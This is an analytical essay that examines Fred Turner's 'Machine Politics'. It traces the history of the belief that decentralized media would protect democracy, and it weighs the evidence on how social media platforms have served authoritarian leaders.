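# Fred Turner's "Machine Politics": the internet, authoritarianism and the promise that technology will democratize

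## The essay, its author and its argument in outline

In *Machine Politics*, an essay in the January 2019 issue of Harper's Magazine, the Stanford media historian Fred Turner argues that today's authoritarians draw strength from forms of communication that Americans first imagined as a way to defeat authoritarians. From the Second World War onward, he writes, liberals wanted media in which ordinary people would speak for themselves, and they expected such media to keep fascism out. Americans now have those media, and Donald Trump and the far right use them with great skill. Turner counts this among the deepest ironies of the present, and he spends most of the essay tracing how it happened and why so few people saw it coming.

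Turner begins with two optimistic predictions about technology. In 1989, some months before the Berlin Wall fell, Ronald Reagan told a thousand British notables in London's Guildhall that the "Goliath of totalitarianism" would fall to "the David of the microchip". Reagan predicted that the communications revolution would do more for human freedom than armies or diplomacy. Six years later Nicholas Negroponte, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expressed a similar hope in his bestseller *Being Digital*. He wrote that "true personalization is now upon us" and that the digital age "cannot be denied or stopped". Negroponte expected central authorities to crumble and peers working together to replace hierarchies.

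Both predictions rely on a contrast between two kinds of media. Mass media, such as radio, newspapers, film and television, send the same material to millions of people at once. Decentralized media let many people choose, speak and answer, with no single sender in charge. The optimists assumed that mass media suit dictators and that decentralized media suit democrats. Turner attacks the second assumption.

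Turner overstates when he says that "most everyone" at the time thought Reagan was right. In an earlier book he cites Shoshana Zuboff's observation that desktop computers and networks in an office can bind employees more tightly to the corporation, so there were doubters. Still, a conservative politician and an MIT professor had made much the same prediction, so the hope was not confined to one party.

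### The books behind the essay

Turner came to the subject through his work on the Vietnam War. After ten years as a journalist in Boston, he had spent several years interviewing combat veterans for *Echoes of Combat* (1996), a book about how Americans remember the war. In the world he was writing about, computers were tools of the military, and hippies, as far as he knew, wanted nothing to do with them. In 1996 he moved to California for graduate school and came across Wired, a magazine with pseudo-psychedelic covers in which former hippies celebrated computers as the key to liberation. He recalls in Jasmine Sun's interview *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)* that he found this "endlessly baffling". He read backward through the magazine to find out where these people had come from.

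*From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) explains how computers came to stand for personal freedom. In 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks to protest against leaders who seemed to regard them as bits of data. By the 1990s, the same technology had become a symbol of personal freedom. Turner grants that smaller and cheaper machines explain part of the change, but he argues that nothing about a computer network requires it to flatten an organization or make anyone psychologically whole. People had to supply that meaning, and he traces it to a circle of writers and entrepreneurs around Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 to recommend tools to people setting up communes. Many of its readers were what Turner calls New Communalists, the part of the counterculture that left politics for communes, shared consciousness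 and small-scale tools. Brand's circle later helped create *Wired*.

The essay takes from this book its account of how an old political hope reached Silicon Valley, along with an argument about blame. Turner rejects the familiar story that business and the state hijacked an innocent counterculture. The New Communalists had turned from politics toward technology and enterprise of their own accord, which made their vision congenial to the insurgent Republicans of the 1990s; Wired put Newt Gingrich, a Republican congressman, on a cover. In *Machine Politics* Turner does say that the far right has "co-opted" the platforms of self-expression. But he explains this much as the earlier book does, by arguing that the right found a weakness the ideal had from the start.

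*The Democratic Surround* (2013) starts the story earlier, in the Second World War. Turner called it "a kind of prequel" when he announced it in *New book from Fred Turner on the long lost history of multimedia*. Its first half, as Turner (2014) explains in the introduction, recounts how American intellectuals worked with artists from the Bauhaus, the German design school, to make a kind of propaganda fit for a democracy. They built displays of many images at once, which Turner calls "surrounds". The essay draws its wartime chapters from this book, along with the thesis, as Linton puts it in the review *The Revolution That Wasn't*, that the radicalism of the 1960s was the culmination of postwar liberalism and not a reaction against it. Without that thesis, Roosevelt's advisers and the hippies would belong to separate stories, and Turner could not speak of a single "decades-long liberal effort"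 to decentralize the media.

Turner connected this history to Trump in 2018, in a short chapter for the collection *Trump and the Media*. Stanford University's profile page *Fred Turner* gives the chapter's title as "Trump on Twitter: How a Medium Designed for Democracy Became an Authoritarian's Mouthpiece". Nicholas Carr's review of the collection, Rough Type's *Media democratization and the rise of Trump*, quotes the chapter's main finding, that decentralization "does not necessarily increase democracy". Turner wrote that decentralized communication can go very well with the personality-centered rule that people used to associate with mass media. John Naughton's Guardian column *Twitter was supposed to spread democracy, not Trump's ravings* (2018) quotes his even shorter statement that "authoritarian charisma is not medium-dependent". Turner ended the chapter, as he would end the essay,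 with an appeal to the rule of law and the institutions that embody it.

The core of *Machine Politics* therefore existed before Harper's printed it. Turner was also trying it out in conversation with Robert Harrison. In *The Multimedia "Surround" and the Forces of Fascism*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described decentralized media as an "ever larger megaphone" for charismatic forces. But neither Carr nor Naughton reports anything from the chapter about how the communes failed or who should own the platforms. Those subjects take up much of the essay's last third, and its case for institutions rests largely on the communes.

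### The argument in five premises

By the end of 2018, the optimism of Reagan and Negroponte no longer seemed justified. Turner points to the Russian bots and troll farms (teams of people paid to post under false identities) that had meddled in American elections, the Facebook posts that observers had linked to genocide in Myanmar, and the men who chanted "Jews will not replace us!" in Charlottesville, Virginia. The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, had raised great hopes for protest organized online, but Turner judges that networked organizing had since helped autocrats watch dissenters more closely. He gives each example a sentence at most and does not show how much of the harm the platforms caused. He treats the examples as events his readers already know and want explained.

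Other writers were looking for the same explanation. Zeynep Tufekci had published *How Social Media Took Us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump* in August 2018. In *How Tech Utopia Fostered Tyranny* (2019), Askonas listed mob violence in India, Myanmar and Mexico that followed misinformation on Facebook and WhatsApp, and blamed what he called Silicon Valley's "smart" paternalism. He traced the trouble to an optimistic view of human nature, whereas Turner traces it to a political theory with a date and named authors, a claim that is easier to check.

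Carr's review reports that Keith Hampton, another contributor to *Trump and the Media*, found "no evidence" that fake news or filter bubbles favored either candidate in the 2016 election. This finding is in some tension with Turner's remark about corrupted elections, but his main argument doesn't depend on social media having decided the election, since he is mostly concerned with how a leader like Trump could come to seem legitimate.

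Turner does not number the steps of his argument. As a set of premises, they run like this:

1. Americans blamed mass media for the rise of fascism. They concluded that decentralized media, in which individuals express themselves, would protect democracy.
2. Cybernetics (the study, dating from the 1940s, of control and communication in machines, people and societies), the communes and Silicon Valley carried this hope forward. They added the idea that engineering could replace politics.
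3. Public self-expression serves authoritarians as well as democrats.
4. Groups without explicit rules fall back on prejudice and on charismatic leaders, whose power rests on their followers' devotion to a person and not on rules or an office.
5. Democracy therefore depends on institutions and law, which platforms cannot supply.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims. They explain why well-meaning people built these systems and failed to see the danger, but a reader could reject both and still accept the conclusion. Self-expression might serve demagogues just as well today even if no wartime committee had ever praised it.

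The conclusion depends much more on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 alone shows only that free expression is not enough to secure a democracy. Democrats and authoritarians could still use the same tools and compete on equal terms. Under premise 4, the charismatic leader tends to win where rules are missing, which would give authoritarians an advantage. Turner's evidence for premise 4 comes from the communes of the 1960s, most of them small groups of white, middle-class young people. The largest open question in the essay is probably how far the communes' troubles predict what happens on a platform the size of Facebook.

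Turner also claims more in some places than premise 3 does. A few clear cases would establish the premise that authoritarians can make good use of social media. But he also writes that social networks "have spawned a new form of authoritarianism". To support that, he would need some reason to think the movement would have been weaker, or at least different in kind, without them.

Turner supports premise 5 with the example of a hospital. He argues that hospitals show the value of being bureaucratic and slow to change, the traits critics have attacked in public institutions since the war. A democracy has to distribute wealth and security as well as let people talk. Groups with conflicting interests must negotiate over who gets what, and an institution must then hold them to the result for years. Turner credits Black Lives Matter and #MeToo with exposing real wrongs, but he argues that the attention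 they won will mean little unless it leads to enforceable laws.

### What is new about the new authoritarianism

Turner argues that the old kind of authoritarianism demanded self-erasure. Fascists prized obedience and submission, and only the dictator could display emotion in public. American liberals of the 1940s therefore emphasized independence and self-awareness, the opposite of what fascism required of its followers. The new kind of authoritarianism invites self-display. Its supporters tell their own stories online in a warm, confessional style, and its leaders win trust the same way, by seeming to hold nothing back. Turner calls this "the politics of authenticity", in which politicians offer their feelings and personal experience as proof that they are genuine. The companies that host all this expression also use it for surveillance, recording it and selling what they learn.

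The bond between leader and followers has changed much less. Turner says that Trump is to his base what Hitler was to many Germans, the living embodiment of the nation. The difference is that the followers now perform too.

Turner never defines authoritarianism, and he switches between that word, "fascism", "totalitarianism" and "despotism". He groups together an elected president who rages on Twitter, a state that tracks protesters and a neo-Nazi website. These may share a media style or a technology, but a country would need quite different measures against each.

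Turner writes about early computers, bots and Facebook's algorithms, and he compares the wartime idea of a museum with virtual reality, but he does not discuss artificial intelligence.

### Publication and early reception

The essay filled nine pages of Harper's. In March 2019 the German monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik published a translation by Karl D. Bredthauer, *Die trügerische Verheißung* (2019), or "The Deceptive Promise". The translation adds subheadings, one of which, "Lob der Institutionen" ("In Praise of Institutions"), summarizes Turner's ending. Indexical's event page *Machine Politics* (2019) announces a free public talk that he gave that November under the essay's English title.

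The early response was modest and came largely from people who already shared Turner's worries. Two of them, the American blogger Tom Sullivan and Fabio Chiusi in Italy, praised the essay without testing its history. In *Alt-governance*, Sullivan summarized it and put more of the blame on the profit motive, which he thought tended to swamp every other social concern. Chiusi called it "un pezzo straordinario" (an extraordinary piece) in a note that a colleague forwarded to a mailing list, *Fabio Chiusi su articolo di Fred Turner "Machine Politics"*. He added the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci's point that whoever wants to change politics must first change culture, and thought the right had understood this better than the left.

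The one real objection among these early notices came from a British site, the Daily Alternative, in *A democracy must do more than allow its citizens to speak*. Its editors welcomed the essay but thought it unfair to many of the civic technologists they knew, especially those working on blockchain and on tools for public participation. They wrote that these people worry a great deal about taking a mere "engineering" approach, want their platforms to lead to real enterprises and face-to-face meetings, and do not regard growth as good in itself. This is a fair point about engineers' attitudes, and Turner himself speaks well of platforms that their users would own as cooperatives. It does less to weaken premise 5, because even a thoughtfully designed platform cannot pass a law or make a powerful group keep to a bargain it has come to regret.

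## Where the hope for democratic media came from

In December 1933 Shepard Stone of the New York Times tried to explain how Germany had fallen so quickly under Hitler's sway. He acknowledged the hunger, political chaos and street violence, but thought propaganda must have drawn people's resentments together. As Turner recounts in *The Democratic Surround*, fear of propaganda was widespread among American intellectuals by the end of the decade. Many of them blamed the medium as well as the message, and worried that people who listened to a single voice on the radio were already practicing for life under a dictator. An American example was Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who broadcast antisemitic and pro-fascist talks to about 3.5 million regular listeners. In a Gallup poll of January 1939, about 67 percent of those listeners said they agreed with him.

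The first half of premise 1, that Americans blamed mass media for fascism, fairly describes educated opinion. The second half, that they turned to decentralized media as the cure, needs narrowing. Turner's own book describes people who shared the fear but drew a different lesson. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which grew out of a class at Columbia's Teachers College in 1937, sent almost 6,000 subscribers a newsletter on how to analyze a news story by looking for the evidence, studying the propagandist's motive and estimating how persuasive the story was. Its founders wanted a better-trained audience and offered no new medium. Turner leaves them out of *Machine Politics*, which makes the history leading to Facebook seem more direct than it was.

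### The Committee for National Morale

The belief in a new kind of medium came from a smaller group, the Committee for National Morale, which Arthur Upham Pope, a historian of Persian art, founded in the summer of 1940. It brought together fifty or sixty social scientists and journalists, including the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and the psychologist Gordon Allport. Roosevelt's cabinet wanted their advice because the government had to unite Americans against fascism, but many people feared that the obvious tools, radio and film, would turn Americans into the obedient followers they were supposed to fight.

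The Committee's members believed that each culture forms a typical personality, and that a nation's politics reflect the personalities of its people. In their view, a democracy therefore needed people with a "democratic personality", which Turner summarizes as highly individual, rational and empathetic, committed to racial and religious diversity, and able to work with others without losing their individuality. Allport wrote in 1942 that in a democracy "every personality can be a citadel of resistance to tyranny". The members thought the right medium would let people practice being this kind of person by choosing among many images and sounds in the company of others.

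Mead and Bateson didn't always stick to this. They also designed a board game on the theme that democracies and dictators play by different rules. In the Library of Congress exhibition *Margaret Mead*, Mead explains that for propaganda purposes the whole family should ideally play it "with Papa explaining the points".

### Road to Victory

Mead thought a museum was close to the ideal medium because visitors could walk around and focus on whatever meant most to them. Turner's main example is *Road to Victory*, which opened at the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York in May 1942. The photographer Edward Steichen, on assignment from the Navy, chose about 150 pictures from tens of thousands. Herbert Bayer, formerly of the Bauhaus, mounted them overhead, underfoot and at angles along a winding ramp. Turner writes that the museum had put the Committee's vision into practice.

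MoMA's own press release, *Museum of Modern Art Opens Road to Victory Exhibition*, gives a less open-ended picture of the visit. Visitors started with buffalo and Indians and went on past farms, small towns and dams to the arms factories. Then they came to a picture of a meeting of America First, the movement against entering the war, captioned with slogans such as "It can't happen to us". Next they saw the destroyer Shaw exploding at Pearl Harbor. Below it was an enlargement of two Japanese envoys laughing, and opposite was a Texas farmer with the caption "War — they asked for it". The visit ended at a forty-foot mural of marching soldiers, with portraits of mothers and fathers in front.

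In the museum's bulletin on the show, Sandburg's *Road to Victory* (1942), Monroe Wheeler wrote that the show's force lay "above all in the sequence of the pictures". He compared each room to a chapter and each photograph to a sentence. Visitors chose their pace and where to look, but not the order of the pictures, and they had little choice about the conclusion. In an invitation to the press, MoMA (1942) openly called the show "one of the most powerful propaganda efforts yet attempted". Yet people seem to have felt free in it. A critic whom Turner quotes refused to say that the show would "mold" anyone's beliefs, because the word smacked of fascism.

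Turner knows that the visitors' freedom had limits. In the introduction to *The Democratic Surround*, he says such displays left people free to choose, "but only from a menu written by experts". In *The Family of Man and the Politics of Attention* (2012), he defended Steichen's later exhibition against critics who saw it as a message to a passive audience, but granted that it invited visitors into a "softer but equally pervasive system of management". *Machine Politics* leaves out this concession and is weaker for it, because someone scrolling through a feed that a company has arranged is in much the same position as a visitor on Bayer's ramp.

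The link between the Committee and the exhibition is also looser than Turner suggests in the essay. The bulletin's credits list the Army, the Navy, several government agencies and the news services, but not the Committee. Turner's case rests on personal acquaintance, which makes influence plausible but does not prove it. He told the interviewer in Alexandre (2014), *From Mass Media to the Digital Revolution*, that New York's artists and social scientists formed "a really small social world" and that the Committee's members knew the Bauhaus refugees.

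According to Eye's *The holiday of a lifetime* (2004), Bayer had also designed a brochure, made entirely from photography and photomontage, for a 1936 exhibition celebrating life in the Third Reich. Although the brochure was not a walk-through display, it is a reason to be wary of assuming that a visual technique is tied to one kind of politics.

After the war the United States Information Agency took multi-image displays abroad to win people away from communism. Visitors could still wander freely, and the agency was already inviting them to express themselves and recording what they said. Turner told Alexandre that at the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow, a computer programmed to answer 40,000 questions about America also recorded what Soviet visitors asked, and that the guides reported each day's conversations to the agency.

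### Wiener and the engineers

The hope reached computing through the mathematician Norbert Wiener. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim at where a plane will be when the shell arrives. Early in the war, Wiener and his colleagues at MIT tried to predict that position by describing gunner, gun, pilot and plane mathematically as a single system. The predictor never worked in battle, but Wiener kept the idea behind it, that the same mathematics could describe people and machines. In 1946 he and other scientists met in New York with social scientists including Mead and Bateson, and over the next seven years they developed cybernetics.

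Wiener shared the Committee's dislike of one-way command. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he wrote that fascists and strong men "prefer an organization in which all orders come from above, and none return". He added the idea of feedback, in which a system uses information about its results to correct itself. In Turner's account, Wiener believed that a society with good feedback would tend toward order, and that computers could improve the flow of information.

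Turner then goes further, writing that Wiener's argument "implied" that the way to democratize society was to take power from politicians and give it to engineers. This is probably the most doubtful sentence in his history. By Turner's own summary, computers were to give decision-makers, including politicians, better data. Wiener also warned in the same book against machines that govern. Responding to a review in which the French friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined a machine for running a state, Wiener wrote that the machine would not seize power on its own. He feared that a few people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as a machine. Two years earlier, in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he had reported that Mead and Bateson wanted him to apply his ideas to society's troubles, and that he did not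 share their hopes.

Turner could reply that an argument can have implications its author would hate. If society is an information system, the people who understand information systems seem like its natural managers. His story also depends only on what later readers took from Wiener. That is a defensible claim about Wiener's influence, but Turner makes a different claim in the essay.

### From the communes to Facebook

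Those readers included the New Communalists. In the essay, Turner estimates that up to 750,000 Americans joined communes between 1965 and 1973, though he told Alexandre "more than a million", counting from 1960. These young people had grown up under the threat of nuclear war and distrusted the bureaucracies that had built the bomb, but they did not want to give up the cars and record players they had also grown up with. The architect Buckminster Fuller, who patented the geodesic dome, offered a solution, which was to use the products of industry for individual growth. The New Left, the part of the youth movement that wanted political change, organized and marched instead.

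The New Communalists kept the Committee's belief that the right kind of mind produces the right kind of society, but they lost much of the Committee's vision for that society. Turner says that the antiracist and sexually egalitarian aims of the 1940s had faded by the late 1960s. Shopping partly took their place. In Turner and Jandrić (2015), *From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene*, Turner says the communards dreamed that "consumption and self-reformation would replace politics".

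The *Whole Earth Catalog* gave the commune settlers something to consume. Before the first issue, Brand and his wife Lois toured the communes in a truck to find out what the settlers needed. Turner told Sun that he counted the entries and found that about 80 percent were books, including Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The *Catalog* printed readers' addresses with their recommendations, so it also showed where the communes were. It sold more than a million copies.

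The evidence that the *Catalog* influenced computing is good, because some of it comes from people who built computers. Steve Jobs compared the *Catalog* to Google in paperback. Alan Kay, whose interface designs shaped Apple's machines, thought of it as "a print version of what the internet was going to be".

In 1985 the entrepreneur Larry Brilliant wanted to put the *Catalog* online. Brand persuaded him to build a place for conversation, the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, where users dialed in to a server and read one another's messages in threads. People who hoped for media with many voices and no center could now pursue that hope on a computer network. The journalist Howard Rheingold, an early member, later described personal computing as "the latest battle in the same campaign" that LSD and radical politics had lost.

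Turner ends this history with Mark Zuckerberg's February 2017 post "Building Global Community". Zuckerberg promised to keep improving Facebook's tools "to give you the power to share your experience", and Turner sees the ideas of both Wiener and the *Catalog* in this promise. The difference is that a global, for-profit company would now build the community. But Turner points only to a resemblance and gives no evidence that Zuckerberg took the idea from either source. Zuckerberg also had his own reasons to praise connection, since his company sells it.

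### Did business spoil it?

A few months before the essay appeared, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi published a column called "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet", which blamed the slogan "information wants to be free". Henry Lieberman and Christopher Fry replied that the things Vardi hated were "pathologies of capitalism, not of utopian hippie ideology". Another correspondent, George Rappolt, argued that a social network is worth little to its first users, so it has to grow fast, which means it has to be free and relies on advertising. The objection applies to anyone who traces the internet's troubles to the 1960s. The story of a fall from grace is still popular. Noah (2026), in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes garage tinkerers who loved the *Catalog* and became oligarchs.

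Turner had already rejected this story in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. Speaking to Sun in 2025, he called it the "Bambi Syndrome", in which all was well until somebody shot Bambi's mother. He pointed out that Brand took the mail-order company L.L. Bean as a model, and that Brand and his friend Paul Hawken thought business was by far the best way to change society. Brand and others who would help launch Wired later consulted for Royal Dutch Shell.

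This shows that the counterculture was not innocent about business, but much of Lieberman's point still holds. Being fond of business is not the same as planning to earn money by watching users, and in the same interview Turner dates the shift to that model to around 2006 to 2008. The counterculture seems to have left the industry with no objections to earning money this way once it became possible.

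In the same set of letters, the journalist John Markoff wrote that he saw "zero evidence" that the WELL or the hippies had played a significant role in creating online culture. He pointed to older and larger systems such as Usenet, CompuServe and thousands of dial-up bulletin boards. The WELL was small, he wrote, and became famous because Brand gave free accounts to technology writers, including Markoff himself. This counts against the idea that online life began on the WELL, but it gives some support to Turner's account of how the internet got its reputation, since the people who explained networks to the public had come to know them through Brand.

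### Conservative roots

Some writers think Silicon Valley's politics had other sources. In *Blum's New Republic Article*, a 2019 mailing-list exchange, Andrew Blum quoted Ingrid Burrington's view that the internet emerged "in a region heavily shaped by libertarian conservatism". Brian Carpenter disagreed with Burrington on the same list, writing that free-market politics came from rich people who endorsed a certain line of academic economics, not from hippies.

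Turner draws on Becca Lewis's research on right-wing YouTube. In a 2025 Guardian article, Lewis argued that the tech industry's reactionary side was visible in the 1990s. She pointed to George Gilder, a conservative who wrote against feminism before he began promoting the microchip. In *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), David Golumbia argued that the language of internet freedom has served the right even when people on the left have used it.

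Turner's account can accommodate much of this, since he has long described the alliance between Brand's circle and Newt Gingrich, who rejected the drugs and free love but liked the entrepreneurs. It is harder to defend his calling the project a "decades-long liberal effort". The first believer he quotes is Ronald Reagan, and he gives no reason to think that Reagan's faith in the microchip came from the communes. If conservatives had their own reasons for the same hope, it is less ironic that the right benefited from it.

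### What the history can explain

Premise 2 is best supported where the same people were involved in two successive stages. Mead and Bateson were involved in both the Committee and cybernetics, and Brand in both the *Catalog* and the WELL. Even in these cases, Linton thinks Turner was willing to overstate the similarities between decades. Linton also finds no clear connection between the multi-image displays and any specific policy.

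A history like this can explain what the builders were looking for and why a system that let everyone speak seemed safe to them, but it cannot show that the system would have behaved differently if they had held other beliefs. Rappolt's reasoning about growth and advertising would apply even to a founder who had never heard of Wiener.

Turner's own record suggests the same limit. In 2015, a year before Trump's election, he told Jandrić that the spread of media could make social differences so visible that authoritarians "will come to seem ridiculous", and that people "can and should hope" for such an effect. He still shared this hope even though he had published both of his histories and knew where it had come from.

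## How self-expression came to serve authoritarian leaders

In *Machine Politics*, Turner explains why more open media did not make authoritarians look ridiculous. He argues that social media companies make money by holding attention, so whatever holds it spreads, and that supporters who hear their own resentments in an unguarded politician's outbursts feel that he stands for them.

### Why an unguarded leader gains trust

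Turner contrasts today's platforms with the WELL, where users tried to get a sense of who the others were and how they might work together. On the big platforms, he writes, computers extract patterns from conversations, and the companies sell user data to advertisers and other media firms in real time. Facebook reported revenue of more than $40 billion in 2017. A company that earns money this way profits from any disclosure that draws a crowd, so its business model gives demagogues and reformers the same opportunity.

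Turner says little about how posts spread, although his argument depends on it. Platforms rank posts largely by predicting which ones will get clicks, comments and viewing time. Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) treats audience measurement as the key mechanism in YouTube politics. Ranking greatly changes what people see. On X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in a chronological feed of followed accounts (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Whether anger gets the most attention is less certain. Several studies have found that hostile and moralizing posts do better, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than moderate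 ones.

Turner's main example is Trump. Commentators on the left often pointed out that the president raged on Twitter, and were amazed that about 40 percent of Americans still thought he was doing a good job. Turner argues that the tirades made Trump look sincere to his fans, who saw "the man just being himself". The tirades also made him look like one of them, because they recognized their own anger in his. They believed that immigrants, women and people of color had taken what was theirs.

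This is plausible, but Turner cites no interviews with Trump's voters, and his only survey evidence about them is the approval figure. Many of that 40 percent may have backed Trump for his party, his tax cuts or his judges, and put up with the tweets. The theory also has to allow for people who saw the same outbursts and were repelled.

Turner sees the same tactic in the #MeToo movement, in which women spoke publicly about sexual harassment and assault. Both Trump and members of #MeToo seek to be heard by showing their inner lives. Turner compares only their style. He says the causes are far from equivalent, and that Trump lies while members of #MeToo were "revealing long-buried truths". Vietnam protesters, civil-rights activists, feminists and gay activists had already made lived experience a basis for political claims. But a confession sounds much the same whether or not it is true, so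 listeners need some other way to check it, such as a reporter's inquiry or a court.

### The alt-right on YouTube

Richard Spencer, the white nationalist who popularized the term "alt-right", told The Atlantic in 2016 that his movement would change the world "by changing consciousness". To Turner, this phrase echoes the commune-builders. He also quotes a leaked style guide from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, which urged its writers to study how Jews had supposedly conquered American culture in the 1960s and to do the same. He concludes that alt-right figures consciously modeled themselves on the counterculture, particularly the New Communalists.

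There is good evidence that the right borrowed consciously, but more from youthful rebellion in general than from the communes. Much of it comes from Lewis's *Alternative Influence*, a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society. Lewis describes a video called "Conservatism is the New Counter-Culture", in which Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy site Infowars, likened his side to the New Left and to punk rock. Other YouTubers claimed to be heirs to the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley. These movements were loud and confrontational, unlike the New Communalists, who mostly wanted to leave mainstream society.

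Lewis studied about 65 political influencers on 81 channels. She found them by a snowball method, noting every guest on an influencer's channel between January 2017 and April 2018 and then checking who appeared on the guest's own channel. She watched hundreds of hours of video and analyzed the transcripts of two channels in depth. The channels had from about 10,000 to about 2.5 million subscribers, and their politics ranged from libertarianism to open white nationalism. All of the influencers opposed feminism, social justice or left-wing politics.

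She found that guest appearances made it easy for viewers to move from milder to more extreme channels. The psychologist Jordan Peterson had never appeared with Spencer, for example, but both had appeared with Carl Benjamin, a YouTuber known for attacking feminism. In January 2018 a debate between Benjamin and Spencer about "scientific racism" was briefly the most popular live video on YouTube, with more than 10,000 people watching.

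Lewis also found the style that Turner describes. The influencers filmed themselves in bedrooms and kitchens, answered viewers' questions, and described how they had come to reject the left. These stories are hard to fact-check because they concern the speaker's own life. Some of the intimacy was staged. Turner says that Candace Owens revealed her conservatism to her parents in a humorous video, but Lewis describes Owens acting out two sketches, in which the parents greet a gay daughter with love and a conservative one with judgment. Lewis adds that a conference funded by the billionaire Koch brothers offered sessions on "being authentic".

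Turner overstates what this study shows. He introduces the 65 as "such right-wing influencers", straight after a passage on the kinds of men who marched in Charlottesville, and says their friendly style makes antisemitism and racist riots seem acceptable. But Lewis's list includes the talk-show host Joe Rogan and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. She makes the narrower argument that mainstream figures lend credibility to extremists by appearing with them. Her method also limits what we can conclude from the network. She found each new person through a guest appearance, so the people on her list were bound to be connected, and she calls her data "illustrative, not comprehensive".

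The larger gap is that a study of producers can't show how many viewers changed their minds, or what those viewers believed beforehand. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, replied to Lewis on this point. They took 35 right-wing channels from her list, leaving out figures such as Rogan, and sorted them into conservatives, the openly white nationalist "alt-right", and an "alt-lite" that enjoyed giving offense but mostly stopped short of white nationalism. Viewing of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017 it fell steeply for the alt-right and alt-lite, although they were uploading more videos, while viewing of the conservatives grew or held steady. YouTube began to demote far-right videos only in January 2019, so that change cannot explain the drop.

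By the time Turner's essay appeared, the most extreme channels on YouTube had been losing viewers for more than a year. Munger and Phillips offer a hypothesis that fits the trends: many viewers already wanted such material but had never had an easy way to get it, and a large part of the audience moved to more mainstream conservatives when they joined YouTube. Eight of the channels they looked for had been suspended or deleted, so the totals may miss some of the audience. Still, the decline counts against the idea that a warm, confessional style is enough to keep drawing people toward white nationalism. The viewers who stayed commented a great deal, which suggests a smaller and more committed community.

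### Are platforms like communes?

The argument so far supports premise 3, that self-expression is available to both sides. Turner uses the communes to argue for premise 4, that authoritarians have an advantage where rules are missing. He writes that the communes had no "explicit, democratically adopted rules" for dividing resources, so people followed unspoken norms instead. Women did traditional women's work, informal racial segregation was common, and charismatic leaders, almost always men, took charge. Lois Brand recalled that on the communes she visited, men did "important stuff" such as framing domes, while she and the other women put small amounts of bleach in the water to keep people from getting sick.

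Jo Freeman, an American feminist, had reached a similar conclusion about the women's liberation movement in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s. Many women's groups refused to have officers or formal rules because hierarchy seemed part of what they were fighting. Freeman argued that every group has a structure. If a group has no written rules for making decisions, a circle of friends makes the decisions, and newcomers can't challenge rules they don't know. She also described a "star system", in which the press chose the movement's spokeswomen because the movement chose none, and the movement had no way to remove them.

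Freeman's essay strengthens Turner's case because she saw hidden power emerge even in groups that had no men to take over. But it also complicates his case, since the power she describes belongs mostly to cliques of friends, who don't need charisma. The "stars" she describes owe their position to outside attention, so they resemble Trump or Spencer more closely than the head of a commune does.

Turner says the communes replicated the racial and sexual dynamics of mainstream America. But mainstream America had plenty of laws, offices and written rules, and for much of its history some of those rules enforced segregation, so a lack of rules can't have produced the prejudice. At most, it left the communes with no means of correcting the prejudice their members brought with them. This weaker claim is probably true, and it is enough to show that good intentions and free expression don't remove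 prejudice on their own, but not that prejudice grows worse without rules.

The comparison with platforms is harder to sustain, because platforms have owners, moderators and penalties, and the communes as Turner describes them had little of the kind. A commune was a small group of people who had to decide who would cook and who would build. Facebook's users don't live together, and they must follow many rules. YouTube paid creators a share of advertising revenue only if they had 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Twitter permanently suspended Trump after his supporters invaded the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Elon Musk reversed the decision after buying the company in 2022. The code that ranks posts is also a kind of rule, since it determines who gets attention.

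Turner could reply that he wrote "democratically adopted" as well as "explicit", and that users never voted on the platforms' rules. That would save part of his comparison with the communes, but the danger would be different. In a commune without rules, power goes to whoever can win over the other members. When a platform's owner sets the rules, the owner has power over even the most charismatic user, as Trump's suspension showed, and we can't learn much about that situation from the communes.

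### What experiments and election results add

Turner's statements vary in strength, suggesting that networks may fail to prevent authoritarianism, help it, or cause it. The evidence that they failed to prevent it is strong, since Trump and Spencer used them freely and Trump won a presidential election. It is harder to establish whether they helped it, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the networks.

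The best evidence that social media helps such leaders comes from an experiment on X. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in some of their opinions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Their party allegiance and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. The question about the investigations is the closest to Turner's subject because it concerns whether a leader should answer to the law.

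Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. People had started following conservative activists while using the ranked feed, and they kept following them afterward. This may explain the results of some earlier experiments, which *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) describes. During the 2020 election, researchers disabled the ranking on Facebook and Instagram or changed users' exposure to partisan sources. These changes altered what people saw but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes.

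X's ranking also cut posts from news organizations by 58 percent and raised posts from political activists by 27 percent. Turner would recognize this shift from institutions to individual voices, but the company's selection of posts produced the effect. The chronological feed, in which people hear from the accounts they have chosen, is closer to what the wartime liberals had hoped for, and it was less favorable to Trump than the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be particular to X in that period, and an owner with other preferences might have produced a different one.

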